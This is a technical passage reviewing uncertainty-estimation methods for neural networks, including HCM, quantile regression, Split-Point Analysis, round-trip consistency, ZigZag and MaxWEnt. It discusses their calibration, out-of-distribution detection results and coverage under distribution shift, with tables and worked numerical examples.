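None of these conversions can correct a bad ranking. They also work poorly for scores of exactly zero, which HCM gives when a direction is wrong but has the right length. Zero times any factor is still zero, so a wrong prediction would keep a zero-width interval. Adding a small constant to every score before calibrating avoids this but widens the intervals for the most certain predictions.

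### HCM's depth test

Choi and colleagues tested HCM on NYU-v2, a set of indoor photographs with measured depths. They reduced the images to 64 by 64 pixels and had a U-Net predict the depth at every pixel. They used 80% of the images for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and added Gaussian noise of random strength to each test image to make the errors vary more.

The tests compared HCM with an ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and evidential regression. Each method used a single factor T, chosen on validation data to bring coverage as close as possible to 68%, 95% and 99.7%.

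| Measure | HCM | Ensemble | MC dropout | Evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage at 1σ | 0.743 | 0.696 | 0.702 | 0.691 |
| Coverage at 2σ | 0.880 | 0.928 | 0.903 | 0.925 |
| Coverage at 3σ | 0.917 | 0.976 | 0.965 | 0.988 |
| Calibration error | 0.216 | 0.184 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.492 | 0.238 | 0.193 | 0.108 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.543 | 0.468 | 0.258 | 0.137 |
| Average prediction error | 0.149 | 0.123 | 0.119 | 0.124 |

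HCM had the best ranking but the worst calibration error. Its intervals at three standard deviations missed 8.3% of the images, compared with the 0.3% expected under a Gaussian distribution. Scaling the intervals by a different factor would not have solved this, because they were already too wide at one standard deviation, and widening them to catch more of the large errors would have made that coverage worse.

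The calibration error in the table is the average gap between mean score and mean error across bins of images grouped by scaled score. HCM's gap of 0.216 is larger than its average error of 0.149, so the scaled score must be far above the actual error for some images. If the scores were only too low, the gap could not exceed the average error, because a score cannot go below zero. The ensemble's scores must also be far too high for some images, since its gap of 0.184 exceeds its error of 0.123.

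HCM's lead over the ensemble depends on which correlation is used. Its Pearson correlation is twice the ensemble's, but its Spearman correlation, which uses only the order, is 0.54 against the ensemble's 0.47. HCM's advantage therefore comes more from a closer linear relationship between its scores and the errors than from better ranking. The added noise probably helps too. Stronger noise causes larger errors, so a score that detects noise in an image will correlate with the error even if it ranks clean images poorly.

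HCM's average prediction error was also 20% higher than the ensemble's. Choi and colleagues attribute this to small mistakes in magnitude and direction that compound when the network multiplies the two. They consider the loss of accuracy limited and the gain in ranking more important.

The coverage figures need careful reading because the group counted whole images instead of single depths. The error rᵢ is the root mean squared error of image i, which counts as covered if

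rᵢ ≤ k·T·uᵢ

The 68–95–99.7 rule describes single Gaussian errors and need not hold for an average over many pixels. Suppose every pixel's error were independent and Gaussian, with a standard deviation equal to the stated uncertainty. Over 4,096 pixels, random variation mostly averages out, so the image's error would typically be within about 1% of that uncertainty. About half the images would fall just below it and half just above, giving coverage of about 50% at one standard deviation and 100% at two. Even a perfect method would therefore miss the 68% and 95% targets.

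Errors in neighbouring pixels are not independent, so the distortion is smaller in practice. The figures can still be used to compare the four methods under one rule, but they do not give the probability that the depth at a particular pixel lies inside its interval, which a robot would need to avoid an obstacle such as a chair.

### Intervals from quantile regression

Simultaneous quantile regression, the method of Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz, needs no conversion because its outputs are already interval limits. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Post-Hoc Split-Point Self-Consistency Verification*, compared its 95% intervals with those of several other methods, including a deep ensemble, on nine standard tabular datasets. They used two measures. One is a coverage error, which measures the gap between intended and observed coverage. The other is the Winkler score, which combines width and coverage. For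 a 95% interval, it is

width + 40 × (distance by which the true value falls outside)

where 40 is 2/0.05. An interval from 0.30 to 0.33 scores 0.03 if it contains the true drag and 0.23 if the true drag is 0.335. Lower is better, so a method gains nothing by making every interval huge.

The coverage error of quantile regression was between 0.01 and 0.08 on eight of the datasets, much like the ensemble's. On the ninth, the yacht data, it was 0.15, compared with 0.08 for the ensemble. By Winkler score, quantile regression beat the ensemble on the power-plant data (18.95 against 19.40) and the protein data (17.31 against 21.23), tied on one dataset, and lost on the other six. Protein is the largest of the nine datasets and yacht the smallest, which fits the pinball loss's tendency to overfit.

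Zhao and Chen also used a cubic curve with strongly skewed noise, for which a Gaussian interval has the wrong shape. The ensemble was poorly calibrated. Quantile regression captured the asymmetry, but its upper limit was too low and its intervals covered too little of the data. Its central prediction was also offset from the true curve because the network predicts the median, which for this noise is about 2.9 below the mean.

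On a depth-estimation task, the coverage error was 0.05 for quantile regression, 0.03 for the ensemble and 0.01 for Monte Carlo dropout. Quantile regression took 3 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 35 for the ensemble and 64 for dropout.

### Split-Point Analysis

Zhao and Chen's own method, Split-Point Analysis, starts from a relation that holds for any set of readings around their mean. Let a be the average distance of the readings above the prediction and b the average distance of those below it. Let M be the average distance of all of them. If the prediction equals the mean, M is the harmonic mean of a and b:

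M = 2ab/(a + b)

The proof takes three steps. Let p be the share of readings above the mean, and leave out any that equal it. Deviations from a mean cancel, so

p·a = (1 − p)·b

Solving for p gives p = b/(a + b). The average distance is M = p·a + (1 − p)·b. Both terms equal ab/(a + b), so M = 2ab/(a + b).

For example, suppose four wind-tunnel runs give 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.34, with a mean of 0.31. If the network predicts the mean, a is 0.03, b is 0.01 and M is 0.015, which equals the harmonic mean of a and b. If it predicts 0.305 instead, a is 0.035, b is 0.005 and M is 0.0125, but the harmonic mean is 0.00875. The mismatch shows that the prediction is not the mean.

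Zhao and Chen use this mismatch as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, in a form that avoids the division:

|2ab − M(a + b)|

They argue that noise only rescales the distances, and so leaves the discrepancy unchanged while bias alters it. Some algebra, which is not in their published argument, shows when this works. For any prediction, the score equals

|a − b| × |mean − prediction|

When the noise is symmetric and the bias is small, a − b is itself proportional to the bias, so the score grows with the square of the bias and hardly depends on the noise, much as Zhao and Chen intend. With skewed noise, a and b differ even when the bias is tiny, so the same bias gets a higher score where the noise is larger.

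A wrong prediction can also score zero. The mean of the four runs is 0.31, but if the network predicts 0.32, the distances above and below are both 0.02 and the identity holds exactly. Zhao and Chen's proposition allows for such balance points, where a equals b.

The method learns a, b, M and two interval limits with a separate five-output network, which takes the last hidden layer of the original network as input. This adds an uncertainty head after training but leaves the original predictions unchanged. The five outputs are separate estimates, and nothing forces them to be consistent on an unfamiliar input, so they can also disagree for reasons other than bias. Zhao and Chen consider this a benefit and compare it to an ensemble.

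The method also uses the identity to correct intervals. Given b and M, the identity implies a value for a. If that value exceeds the network's own estimate of a, the method widens the upper part of the interval in proportion. It treats the lower part the same way and never narrows an interval.

| Dataset | Coverage error, before → after | Winkler score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 0.14 → 0.07 | 16.36 → 15.94 |
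| Boston housing | 0.05 → 0.03 | 20.33 → 19.65 |
| Energy | 0.08 → 0.05 | 7.82 → 8.12 |
| Protein | 0.01 → 0.02 | 16.55 → 17.80 |

The correction reduced the coverage error on six of the nine datasets and raised it on two. It helped most where the original intervals were too narrow. On the protein data, where the intervals were already good, it just made them wider. This is expected, because the correction can only widen intervals. Zhao and Chen defend this by arguing that slight over-coverage is safer than under-coverage.

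Ranking was weaker than calibration here, the reverse of HCM's result. The Spearman correlation between the discrepancy score and the error was lower than the ensemble's on six of the nine datasets. On the naval data, for example, it was 0.58, against 0.79 for the ensemble.

### Good calibration overall, poor calibration in a subgroup

*Round-Trip Consistency* (Scheinker, 2026) measures a case where an average hides a failure. The network simulates a magnetised gas one step at a time and uses each prediction as input for the next, so its errors build up. It is a diffusion model, which produces each step by gradually removing noise, and it is trained to minimise a squared error. An extra input sets whether it steps forward or backward in time.

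To estimate the error after i steps, the user runs the simulation forward i steps and then backward i steps. The backward run should return to the known starting state. The score C is the mean squared difference between the starting state and the state the backward run reaches. The estimate takes about twice the computation of the forward run alone and uses one network with no uncertainty head.

Like ZigZag, the design compares an answer with itself after a second run, but its loss does not reward the network for returning to its starting point. Forward and backward steps are separate prediction tasks, each with its own correct answer from the data. Scheinker notes that a network whose backward step was the exact algebraic inverse of its forward step would always return to the start, so its score would be uninformative.

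Errors in the two directions could still cancel, so a small score is not proof of a small error. Scheinker derives a bound on how badly this can mislead. Let E be the true mean squared error after i steps, and let δ be the size of the backward run's own error when it starts from the true final state. Suppose a single backward step never shrinks the distance between two states by more than a factor μ. Then

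√E ≤ √2 · μ⁻ⁱ · (√C + δ)

If μ were 0.95, the factor μ⁻ⁱ would be 1.7 after 10 steps and about 60 after 80 steps. The guarantee is therefore useful for short simulations but becomes nearly useless as they get longer.

Scheinker fitted two curves to convert the raw score, C, into an error estimate. One predicts the logarithm of the error from the logarithm of C, and the other predicts how far the actual value will scatter around that prediction. Scores outside the fitted range are treated as if they lay at its nearest edge. Scheinker fitted the curves on simulations from the training set and tested them on 50 new simulations at 98 depths each, or 4,900 predictions.

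The predicted errors were well calibrated overall. They were within a factor of 1.14 of the true error in 68% of cases and within 1.29 in 95%. Coverage was 66.3% at one standard deviation and 95.1% at two, and the miscalibration area was 0.013. A curve that predicted the error from the number of steps alone had a miscalibration area of 0.059, and its predictions were within a factor of 1.92 of the true error in 95% of cases. The round-trip score therefore adds information about each simulation beyond the fact that errors grow with time.

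When the predictions were separated by depth, the miscalibration area reached 0.27 at individual depths of 40 steps or more, about as bad as the 0.29 of the six overconfident predictions. The pooled figure of 0.013 is twenty times smaller only because errors in opposite directions at different depths cancel. A user who planned to stop every simulation at 80 steps would therefore learn little from it.

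Adding the number of steps and the simulation's average score to the curve reduced the area from 0.23 to 0.09 at 40 steps, but only from 0.27 to 0.22 at 80 steps. Computing the average score also requires the whole run, so this form of the correction is better for assessing a finished simulation than for deciding when to stop one.

The round-trip score adds more when the cases differ more in difficulty. In the magnetised-gas simulations, difficulty varied by about 28%, and the rank correlation between score and error at a fixed depth was between 0.91 and 0.98. In simulations of a turbulent layer between hot and cold gas, difficulty varied by only 11%, the correlation was 0.11, and the number of steps alone predicted the error better than the score did.

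A third test, on turbulent fluid flow, shows why the data for the conversion should be held out from training. The network's errors on new simulations were on average 4.8 times its errors on the training simulations. A curve fitted to the training errors would have made the intervals far too narrow, so Scheinker used validation data instead.

That test also allowed a comparison with LE-PDE-UQ, an existing method that adds a variance head. The miscalibration area was 0.100 for the round-trip score, 0.058 for one network with the head and 0.014 for an ensemble of ten such networks. Combining the round-trip score with the spread of five repeated samples gave 0.082, the best result among the variants that needed no extra training. Adding the head raised the relative prediction error of LE-PDE-UQ from 0.189 to 0.211, while the round-trip check leaves its network's predictions unchanged. But Scheinker's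 network had a higher error, 0.244, so on this benchmark the single network with a variance head was both more accurate and better calibrated.

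## Rejecting unfamiliar inputs: how it is tested and what the tests found

Calibration tests mostly use held-out data from the same source as the training data. Rejection tests also require inputs from a different source. In the standard version, researchers train a network on one dataset, such as handwritten digits, and mix that dataset's test images with images from a foreign dataset, such as pictures of clothing. They check whether the network gives the foreign images higher uncertainty scores. The test doesn't require correct answers for the foreign images, so it works even though a picture of a shirt has no correct digit.

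Suppose four ordinary cars have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and two three-wheelers have scores of 5 and 8. The three-wheeler has the higher score in seven of the eight possible pairs of one three-wheeler and one ordinary car, so the AUROC is 0.875.

The false-alarm rate at 95% detection is the share of familiar inputs that a user rejects when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the foreign ones. With only two three-wheelers, the user has to catch both, so the threshold is 5. That threshold also rejects the ordinary car with a score of 6, so the false-alarm rate is 25%.

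Precision is the share of rejected inputs that are foreign, and the precision-recall area averages precision over all levels of detection. A threshold of 8 rejects one three-wheeler and no ordinary cars, so precision is 1. A threshold of 5 rejects both three-wheelers and one ordinary car, so precision is 2/3. The area is the average of these two precisions, 0.83.

Unlike the other two measures, the area under the precision-recall curve depends on the proportion of foreign inputs in the test. With ten times as many ordinary cars and the same spread of scores, the AUROC and the false-alarm rate stay the same, but the precision at a threshold of 5 falls to 2/12 and the area falls to 0.58. For a random score, the area roughly equals the proportion of foreign inputs.

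### Thresholds and false alarms

A deployed system needs a threshold, and a common choice is the 95th percentile of the validation scores. *Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) shows that the share of unfamiliar inputs caught can vary widely.

They applied this threshold to a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A score based on the classifier's largest raw output missed 52% of a set of nature photographs and 85% of SSB-Hard, a set of images that resemble ImageNet's classes. A score based on the distance to the nearest validation images missed 10.5% of a set of textures but 87% of SSB-Hard.

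The validation inputs should also be ones that were not used to fit the score. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz set the thresholds on half of ImageNet's validation images and tested them on the other half. For three of the four scores, the overall error was nearly the same on both halves. For the fourth, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average of the nearest class, the error rose from 24.9% to 34.1%. An increase this large suggests that the threshold rejected far more than 5% of the familiar images in the second half.

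Even a threshold that works as intended can produce mostly false alarms if anomalies are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an anomaly, and the threshold rejects 90% of anomalies and 5% of ordinary inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, it would reject 90 of the 100 anomalies and 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary inputs, so only 1.8% of the rejected inputs would be anomalies. In a benchmark with equal numbers of anomalies and ordinary inputs, that figure would be 95%.

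For half the alarms to be real when anomalies are this rare, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09% with no loss of detection. The threshold would then lie above the 99.9th percentile of the validation scores. With 1,000 validation inputs, that percentile depends on the one or two largest scores, so estimating it reliably requires many thousands of inputs.

### Scores in different units

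An error bar on a drag prediction is in units of drag, but an anomaly score may be a distance between hidden features or a reconstruction error. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz describe a similar mismatch in classifiers, where an anomaly score that grows more slowly than the class scores may be too small to outweigh a confident class score on an unfamiliar image.

Their remedy, unified uncertainty calibration, treats "unfamiliar" as an extra class. It relabels the 5% of validation images with anomaly scores above the threshold as unfamiliar, then fits a curve that converts anomaly scores to the scale of the class scores. A cat-or-dog classifier can then output probabilities of 0.1 for cat, 0 for dog and 0.9 for unfamiliar, instead of accepting or rejecting with total confidence.

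With the nearest-neighbour score, the method reduced the share of nature photographs missed from 58.5% to 51.1%, but the share of SSB-Hard images missed fell only from 87.1% to 85.1%. The method learns to recognise unfamiliar images from the most unusual familiar ones, which may not resemble images that are actually unfamiliar.

### ZigZag's experiments

Durasov and colleagues tested ZigZag on seven tasks, comparing it with ensembles of five networks and Monte Carlo dropout using five passes. They scored the single network by the entropy of its class probabilities (how evenly they are spread) for classification, and by a predicted variance for regression. The table gives the AUROC.

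| Training data | Foreign data | ZigZag | Ensemble | MC dropout | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Clothing | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.953 | 0.773 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.901 | 0.915 | 0.854 | 0.825 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Face photographs, for age | Cartoon faces | 0.773 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.564 |
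| Aerofoils, for lift-to-drag ratio | Best 5% of designs | 0.992 | 0.972 | 0.897 | 0.690 |
| Cars, for drag | Most streamlined cars | 0.956 | 0.954 | 0.851 | 0.755 |
| Cars, for surface pressure | Most streamlined cars | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

ZigZag did slightly better than the ensemble on the four regression tasks and slightly worse on the three classification tasks. The digits result also suggests that its second pass did more than reproduce the first answer. If it had only done that, ZigZag would have ranked images by ordinary confidence, and the single network's entropy, a similar score, reached only 0.773.

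Most of the gaps between ZigZag and the ensemble are too small to interpret. Each figure is an average over three training runs, and the paper gives the spread between runs only for digits and CIFAR-10. On digits, the gap of 0.002 is well within the spread. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble leads by 0.014, which is several times the standard deviation of either method.

Compared with a single network, ZigZag used the same amount of memory, twice the prediction time and 1 to 1.3 times the training time. The ensemble used five times as much of each as a single network. These timings assume that the ensemble's members run one after another. With enough hardware they could all run at once, whereas ZigZag's second pass can't start until the first finishes. The ensemble's predictions were also more accurate, with an average error of 4.47 years when predicting age from faces, compared with 4.63 for ZigZag.

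For the same prediction time, ZigZag was better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In the group's tests with only two or three samples, every sampling method scored lower than ZigZag, and an ensemble of two scored 0.53 on ImageNet. A pair of networks, one for the prediction and one for its variance, takes as long to predict as ZigZag and scored 0.878 on aerofoils and 0.849 on car drag.

The high scores on aerofoils and cars may be partly due to how the unfamiliar inputs were chosen. Durasov and colleagues simulated 2,000 wing profiles, held out the 5% with the highest lift-to-drag ratios, and trained on profiles with ratios from 0 to 60. The true ratios of the held-out profiles therefore all lie above the training range. If the network extrapolates even slightly, those profiles get the highest predictions, and an engineer could pick them out from the predicted ratio alone. The paper does not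 include this baseline.

The foreign cars also have the lowest drag, so the test does not show how ZigZag would respond to a three-wheeler with ordinary drag. The cartoon faces are a better test of unfamiliar appearance because the group did not choose them by age. In that test, ZigZag gave the real face the higher score in nearly a quarter of comparisons.

In the ImageNet test, the unfamiliar inputs came from ImageNet-O, a set of photographs designed to be hard for classifiers. All ten methods scored between 0.50 and 0.56 at telling these from ImageNet photographs, which is close to chance. ZigZag ranked its predictions on familiar ImageNet photographs well, with an rAULC (a measure of error ranking, where 1 is perfect) of 0.82, but this gave it almost no ability to reject the unfamiliar ones.

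The paper's rAULC values for regression look low. On aerofoils, they were 0.068 for ZigZag, 0.062 for the ensemble and 0.008 for the single network, where 0 is a random order. They are low largely because the formula uses the inverse of the average error. A perfect ordering starts with errors close to zero, whose inverse is very large, so ordinary orderings look poor by comparison. For example, suppose the errors on 380 test profiles were spread evenly from zero to some maximum. A score that put the half with the smaller errors first, but in random order within each half, would have an rAULC of only about 0.14. The published values can be used to compare methods, but not to judge how good the ranking is.

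### When better ranking leaves detection unchanged

Temperature scaling divides a classifier's raw outputs by a constant, chosen on validation data, before converting them to probabilities. With ten classes, this can change the order of the images because it changes how much the less likely classes add to the entropy. On digits, scaling improved the single network's ranking of errors, raising its rAULC from 0.712 to 0.857. It did not help to detect clothing, where the AUROC went from 0.773 to 0.768, and the constant had been chosen on digits alone.

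Foreign images that look more like the training data are not always harder to detect. Durasov and colleagues also trained on the digits 0 to 4 and treated 5 to 9 as foreign, which they intended as a harder test. The single network's AUROC was 0.929, much higher than its result on clothing. ZigZag reached 0.994 and the ensemble 0.979.

An ordinary autoencoder, the model behind ZigZag's analogy, showed the opposite pattern. Its reconstruction error detected clothing with an AUROC of 0.94, but the unfamiliar digits with an AUROC of only 0.60. For house numbers against CIFAR-10 photographs, the AUROC was 0.38, worse than guessing, because the autoencoder usually reconstructed the unfamiliar house numbers better than the familiar photographs. House numbers are probably easier to reconstruct because they are simpler pictures.

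The comparison also included Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz's orthonormal certificates. These functions take a network's hidden features as input and are trained to output zero on familiar data. Their AUROC was higher than the single network's and lower than ZigZag's on all six tasks: 0.934 on digits, 0.851 on CIFAR-10, 0.52 on ImageNet, 0.658 on face ages, 0.874 on aerofoils and 0.831 on car drag. Durasov and colleagues used five certificates per task, each a small network, and a larger set might have detected more unfamiliar inputs.

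### HCM on images

Choi and colleagues tested HCM with OpenOOD, a standard set of datasets and rules for comparing detectors. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10. Of the six foreign datasets, two "near" ones contained photographs similar in kind to CIFAR-10's, and four "far" ones contained digits, house numbers, textures or scenes. The table averages the published results for each dataset.

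| Method | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | False alarms at 95% detection, all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCM | 0.822 | 0.865 | 69% |
| HCM with mixed images | 0.879 | 0.903 | 42% |
| Ordinary class confidence | 0.867 | 0.887 | 37% |
| Ensemble of five | 0.889 | 0.909 | 30% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.881 | 0.926 | 31% |

Plain HCM was worse at rejecting unfamiliar inputs than using an ordinary classifier's highest class probability, which takes no extra work. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the one-hot labels, which push predictions too strongly towards single classes, and so towards scores of zero.

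Their remedy is mixup, which blends training images and their labels. A blend of 60% cat and 40% dog has the label (0.6, 0.4), whose length is 0.72, so the network learns to output shorter vectors for images between classes. This requires training the direction output on the blended label itself, because HCM's strict definition divides the label by its length, which would bring the length back to one.

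With mixing, HCM had a higher AUROC than ordinary confidence but more false alarms at 95% detection. This can happen because AUROC covers every threshold, while the false-alarm rate at 95% detection depends on the foreign images that are hardest to catch. A user who needs to catch nearly all anomalies would therefore prefer ordinary confidence.

In the table, only HCM was trained with mixed images. When Choi and colleagues trained the other methods with mixed images too, the average AUROC of ordinary confidence fell from 0.881 to 0.844. The ensemble improved slightly to 0.912 and nearest neighbours to about 0.93. HCM gained the most from mixing, reaching 0.903 in this comparison, but still scored below both.

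HCM's advantage is speed. It took 0.19 milliseconds per image, about the same as ordinary confidence, while the ensemble took 0.25 to 0.38 and nearest neighbours took 0.51 to 0.66.

HCM compared more favorably with ordinary confidence on text. Choi and colleagues trained a classifier on news topics and used four other text collections as unfamiliar inputs. HCM's AUROC ranged from 0.918 to 0.972, clearly higher than that of ordinary confidence on three collections and almost equal on the fourth. But a method based on the density of the training features reached about 0.97 on all four, and its false-alarm rate at 95% detection was 5% to 6%, compared with 13% to 34% for HCM.

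### How the foreign data change the ranking of methods

Most of ZigZag's tasks have a single foreign dataset, and another choice could have changed how the methods ranked. de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization*, tested this kind of change on eight tabular datasets. They ordered each dataset along the direction in which its inputs vary most, then separated the middle half from the two outer quarters. In one test they trained on the middle half and treated the outer quarters as foreign, and in the other they did the reverse.

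The paper's own method, MaxWEnt, starts from a trained network and learns a range for each weight. It makes the ranges as wide as possible while keeping the error on the training data low. The network then makes 50 predictions with weights drawn from these ranges, and the spread of the predictions contributes to the uncertainty score. A stronger version, MaxWEnt-SVD, varies the weights in combinations that have little effect on familiar inputs. The table shows the average AUROC of five of the 13 methods, with their ranks.

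| Method | Outer data foreign | Middle data foreign |
|---|---|---|
| MaxWEnt-SVD, one network | 0.882 (2nd) | 0.861 (2nd) |
| Five Bayesian networks | 0.814 (4th) | 0.592 (11th) |
| One Bayesian network | 0.789 (6th) | 0.507 (13th) |
| Deep ensemble | 0.759 (9th) | 0.676 (7th) |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.758 (10th) | 0.689 (5th) |

A Bayesian network also learns a distribution over its weights, but under a penalty that keeps them near zero. It beat the deep ensemble in the first test but performed at chance level in the second. The middle data are generally harder to detect because the training data on both sides constrain the predictions between them.

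The changes were larger on individual datasets. On power-plant data, the deep ensemble's AUROC was 0.849 when the outer data were foreign and 0.435 when the middle data were. On energy data, the same switch raised it from 0.810 to 0.992. On wine data, it was below 0.5 in both tests, so the ensemble was usually more certain about the foreign wines than the familiar ones. De Mathelin and colleagues ran each experiment once, so small differences mean little, but a drop from 0.849 to 0.435 is unlikely to be due to chance.

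None of the 13 methods is a one- or two-pass design like HCM or ZigZag. The results still give reason to doubt any ranking based on a single dataset of unfamiliar inputs, such as ZigZag's lead over the ensemble on cartoon faces.

Good detection came with worse calibration. On familiar test data, MaxWEnt's intervals were on average more than 50 times as wide as the deep ensemble's. De Mathelin and colleagues suggest using the full weight ranges to compute a rejection score, then narrower ranges to compute the prediction and error bar for inputs that pass. With the narrower ranges, MaxWEnt-SVD's intervals were about as wide as the ensemble's.

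### The objection to these tests

Suppose every car in the training photographs is blue, and the foreign photographs show the same models in red. Paint colour does not affect drag, so the network can predict drag just as well for the red cars and need not be less certain. The standard test would still count its low uncertainty scores on those cars as failures. It would also count rejecting a blurred photograph of a blue car as a false alarm, even though the blur might justify the rejection. Li and colleagues state the general objection in the title of their 2025 paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

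Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz ask a similar question about known shapes in new colours. They point out that a classifier discards information its task does not need, although some of it could reveal an unfamiliar input. For example, a network that predicts drag from a car's outline may ignore the number of wheels. They suggest building the anomaly score separately from the classifier, but still expect any system to miss most of the ways inputs can differ. They think this suggests that estimating uncertainty is impossible without strong assumptions.

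De Mathelin and colleagues defend detection tests as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, which researchers cannot measure directly. They define it by the range of predictions from all networks that fit the training data, and nobody can list all those networks. Coverage is no substitute because it depends on the recorded answer, which can be wrong.

In one example, a camera counts vehicles. After 17:30, water drops on the lens hid many cars, and the person labelling the images counted only the visible ones. A deep ensemble confidently gave almost the same count as the labeller, so a coverage test would probably favour it. MaxWEnt became very uncertain, which was more appropriate because nobody could tell how many cars were there.

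Another answer is to define "unfamiliar" by the task. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz's benchmark includes drawings and corrupted photographs of ImageNet's classes, and it counts rejecting a drawn dog as an error. This definition resolves the case of the red cars but not that of the blurred photograph, which belongs to a known class but may still be safer to reject.

Detection is weakest as a proxy for likely error when a score separates two datasets by a difference unrelated to the possible answers, such as image brightness. Detection results are therefore relevant to a user who wants an alarm for unusual inputs, but they are poor evidence that a score reflects the likely error. The earlier comparison on CIFAR-10H supports this distinction, because methods ranked differently on detection and on avoidable error.

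### Detecting errors directly

A user who cares mainly about bad predictions can test for those instead. Altieri, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Norms*, call a regression network unreliable at an input x if

P(E > ε | x) > γ

where E is the size of the error, ε is the largest acceptable error and γ is the largest acceptable risk of exceeding it. Suppose ε is 0.01 in drag and γ is 10%. If a car's readings scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.005, the risk is about 5% and the user accepts the prediction. If the prediction is also 0.005 too high, the risk rises to 16% and the user rejects it. The rule covers noise and model error together, and whether the car looks unfamiliar does not matter.

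Altieri and colleagues prove that no other test detects more of the unreliable predictions at the same false-alarm rate. The test requires the true distribution of errors at each input, which has to be estimated, for example by simultaneous quantile regression. The test is also useless if the risk is the same for every input, because the risk then can't be used to distinguish good predictions from bad ones.

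To reduce the effect of estimation errors, the group proposes scoring each input by the expected value of h(E₁, E₂), where E₁ and E₂ are two independent errors at that input and h measures how different they are. If h is the squared difference, the score is twice the variance of the error. A prediction that was always wrong by exactly 0.05 would then score zero, so the choice of h matters. Altieri and colleagues report that their detectors consistently outperformed common baselines on several regression tasks.

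A risk estimate based on familiar data is still an extrapolation when applied to the three-wheeler. In aerodynamics, a simulator can provide the missing evidence by calculating the correct drag for an unfamiliar shape. Durasov and colleagues already have simulated drag values for their foreign cars, so they could report how many of the rejected cars and how many of the accepted cars had unacceptable errors.

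## Whether calibration survives a change in conditions

Many changes after deployment alter the inputs but leave the task the same. A hospital buys a new scanner, a camera lens gets dirty, or winter brings snow that the training images lacked. The inputs still have correct answers, so a test can check whether the network's intervals contain those answers.

### Why an old correction stops working

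Suppose a network predicts the drag of cars with Gaussian errors that have a standard deviation of 0.010, and it predicts a σ of 0.010 for every car. Its 95% intervals extend 0.0196 either side of the prediction and contain 95% of the true values. On a new range of cars, the standard deviation of the errors doubles to 0.020, but the predicted σ stays the same. The 95% intervals now extend 0.98 standard deviations of the new errors either side and contain 67% of the true values. The coverage of the 90% intervals falls to 59%.

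The best calibration factor was 1 for the old cars and is 2 for the new ones. An engineer can't infer the new value from the old data and needs drag measurements of the new cars to find it.

Conformal prediction also loses its guarantee, because the new cars come from a different source than the held-out ones. If the errors double and the scores do not, the ratios of error to score also double. With many held-out cars, the threshold for 95% coverage is about 1.96, and a third of the new ratios exceed it instead of the intended 5%.

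Both corrections would still work if the score doubled when the errors doubled. A self-reported score therefore has to rise in proportion to the error to stay calibrated, while ranking only requires that larger errors get higher scores.

Some changes don't affect the input. If a worn sensor doubles the scatter of the wind tunnel's readings, the car shapes stay the same, and so does any score the network computes from them. The intervals then become too narrow without warning.

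### Coverage on twelve image datasets

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, measured the loss of coverage on image tasks. They assembled eight datasets and made four variants, each with between 6,592 and 20,614 training images of 64 by 64 pixels. The target is always a single number, such as a count of cells or the volume of a heart chamber.

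They compared five ways of making 90% intervals, all with the same type of image network (a ResNet34):

- The conformal method uses a plain network with one output and gives every image an interval of the same width.
- The plain ensemble takes the width from the disagreement of five such networks.
- The variance head predicts the width from each image.
- The variance-head ensemble combines five networks that each have one.
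- Quantile regression uses two output heads, one for each limit of the interval, and takes the midpoint as the prediction.

The group then shifted the limits of each method's intervals by a constant so that the intervals contained exactly 90% of the validation targets. The table gives the percentage of test targets inside them.

| Task | Change from training to test | Conformal | Plain ensemble | Variance head | Variance-head ensemble | Quantile |
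|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell count | None | 91 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Cell count | From 50–150 cells to 1–200 | 55 | 50 | 54 | 59 | 52 |
| Cell count | Adds the missing 50–150 | 64 | 68 | 66 | 71 | 64 |
| Chair angle | None | 91 | 91 | 90 | 91 | 91 |
| Chair angle | From 15–75° to 0–90° | 62 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 66 |
| Chair angle | Adds the missing 30–60° | 66 | 75 | 69 | 73 | 70 |
| Wealth, from satellite images | Other African countries | 87 | 87 | 84 | 87 | 82 |
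| Heart chamber volume | From contracted to filled hearts | 60 | 71 | 73 | 80 | 71 |
| Brain tumour size | Other scans, split at random | 89 | 88 | 87 | 87 | 88 |
| Skin lesion size | From Austria to Australia | 71 | 74 | 80 | 82 | 72 |
| Area of cell nuclei | Other hospitals and staining | 84 | 81 | 59 | 55 | 68 |
| Area of buildings | From US cities to rural Austria | 64 | 77 | 70 | 81 | 76 |

All five methods were well calibrated on the two tasks without a shift, and none reached 90% coverage on any of the other ten. Because the cell and chair images are synthetic, we can work out where the misses fell. If the test counts are evenly spread, half of them lie in the training range of 50 to 150. Intervals that covered 90% of those and none of the rest would have 45% coverage, and the measured coverage is 50% to 59%. For chair angles, the same calculation gives 60%, against a measured 61%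 to 66%. The intervals therefore missed most of the targets outside the training range.

Gustafsson and colleagues made three intermediate versions of the wider cell-count test, each extending the range a little further, and coverage dropped at each step. The loss of coverage was harder to predict on the real datasets. The group also tested the building network on Vienna and on a county in Washington State, where they thought the shift might be smaller than in rural Austria, but found no clear trend. Across the datasets, coverage was generally worse where the prediction error had risen more between validation and test, but a user can calculate that rise only with correct answers from the new conditions.

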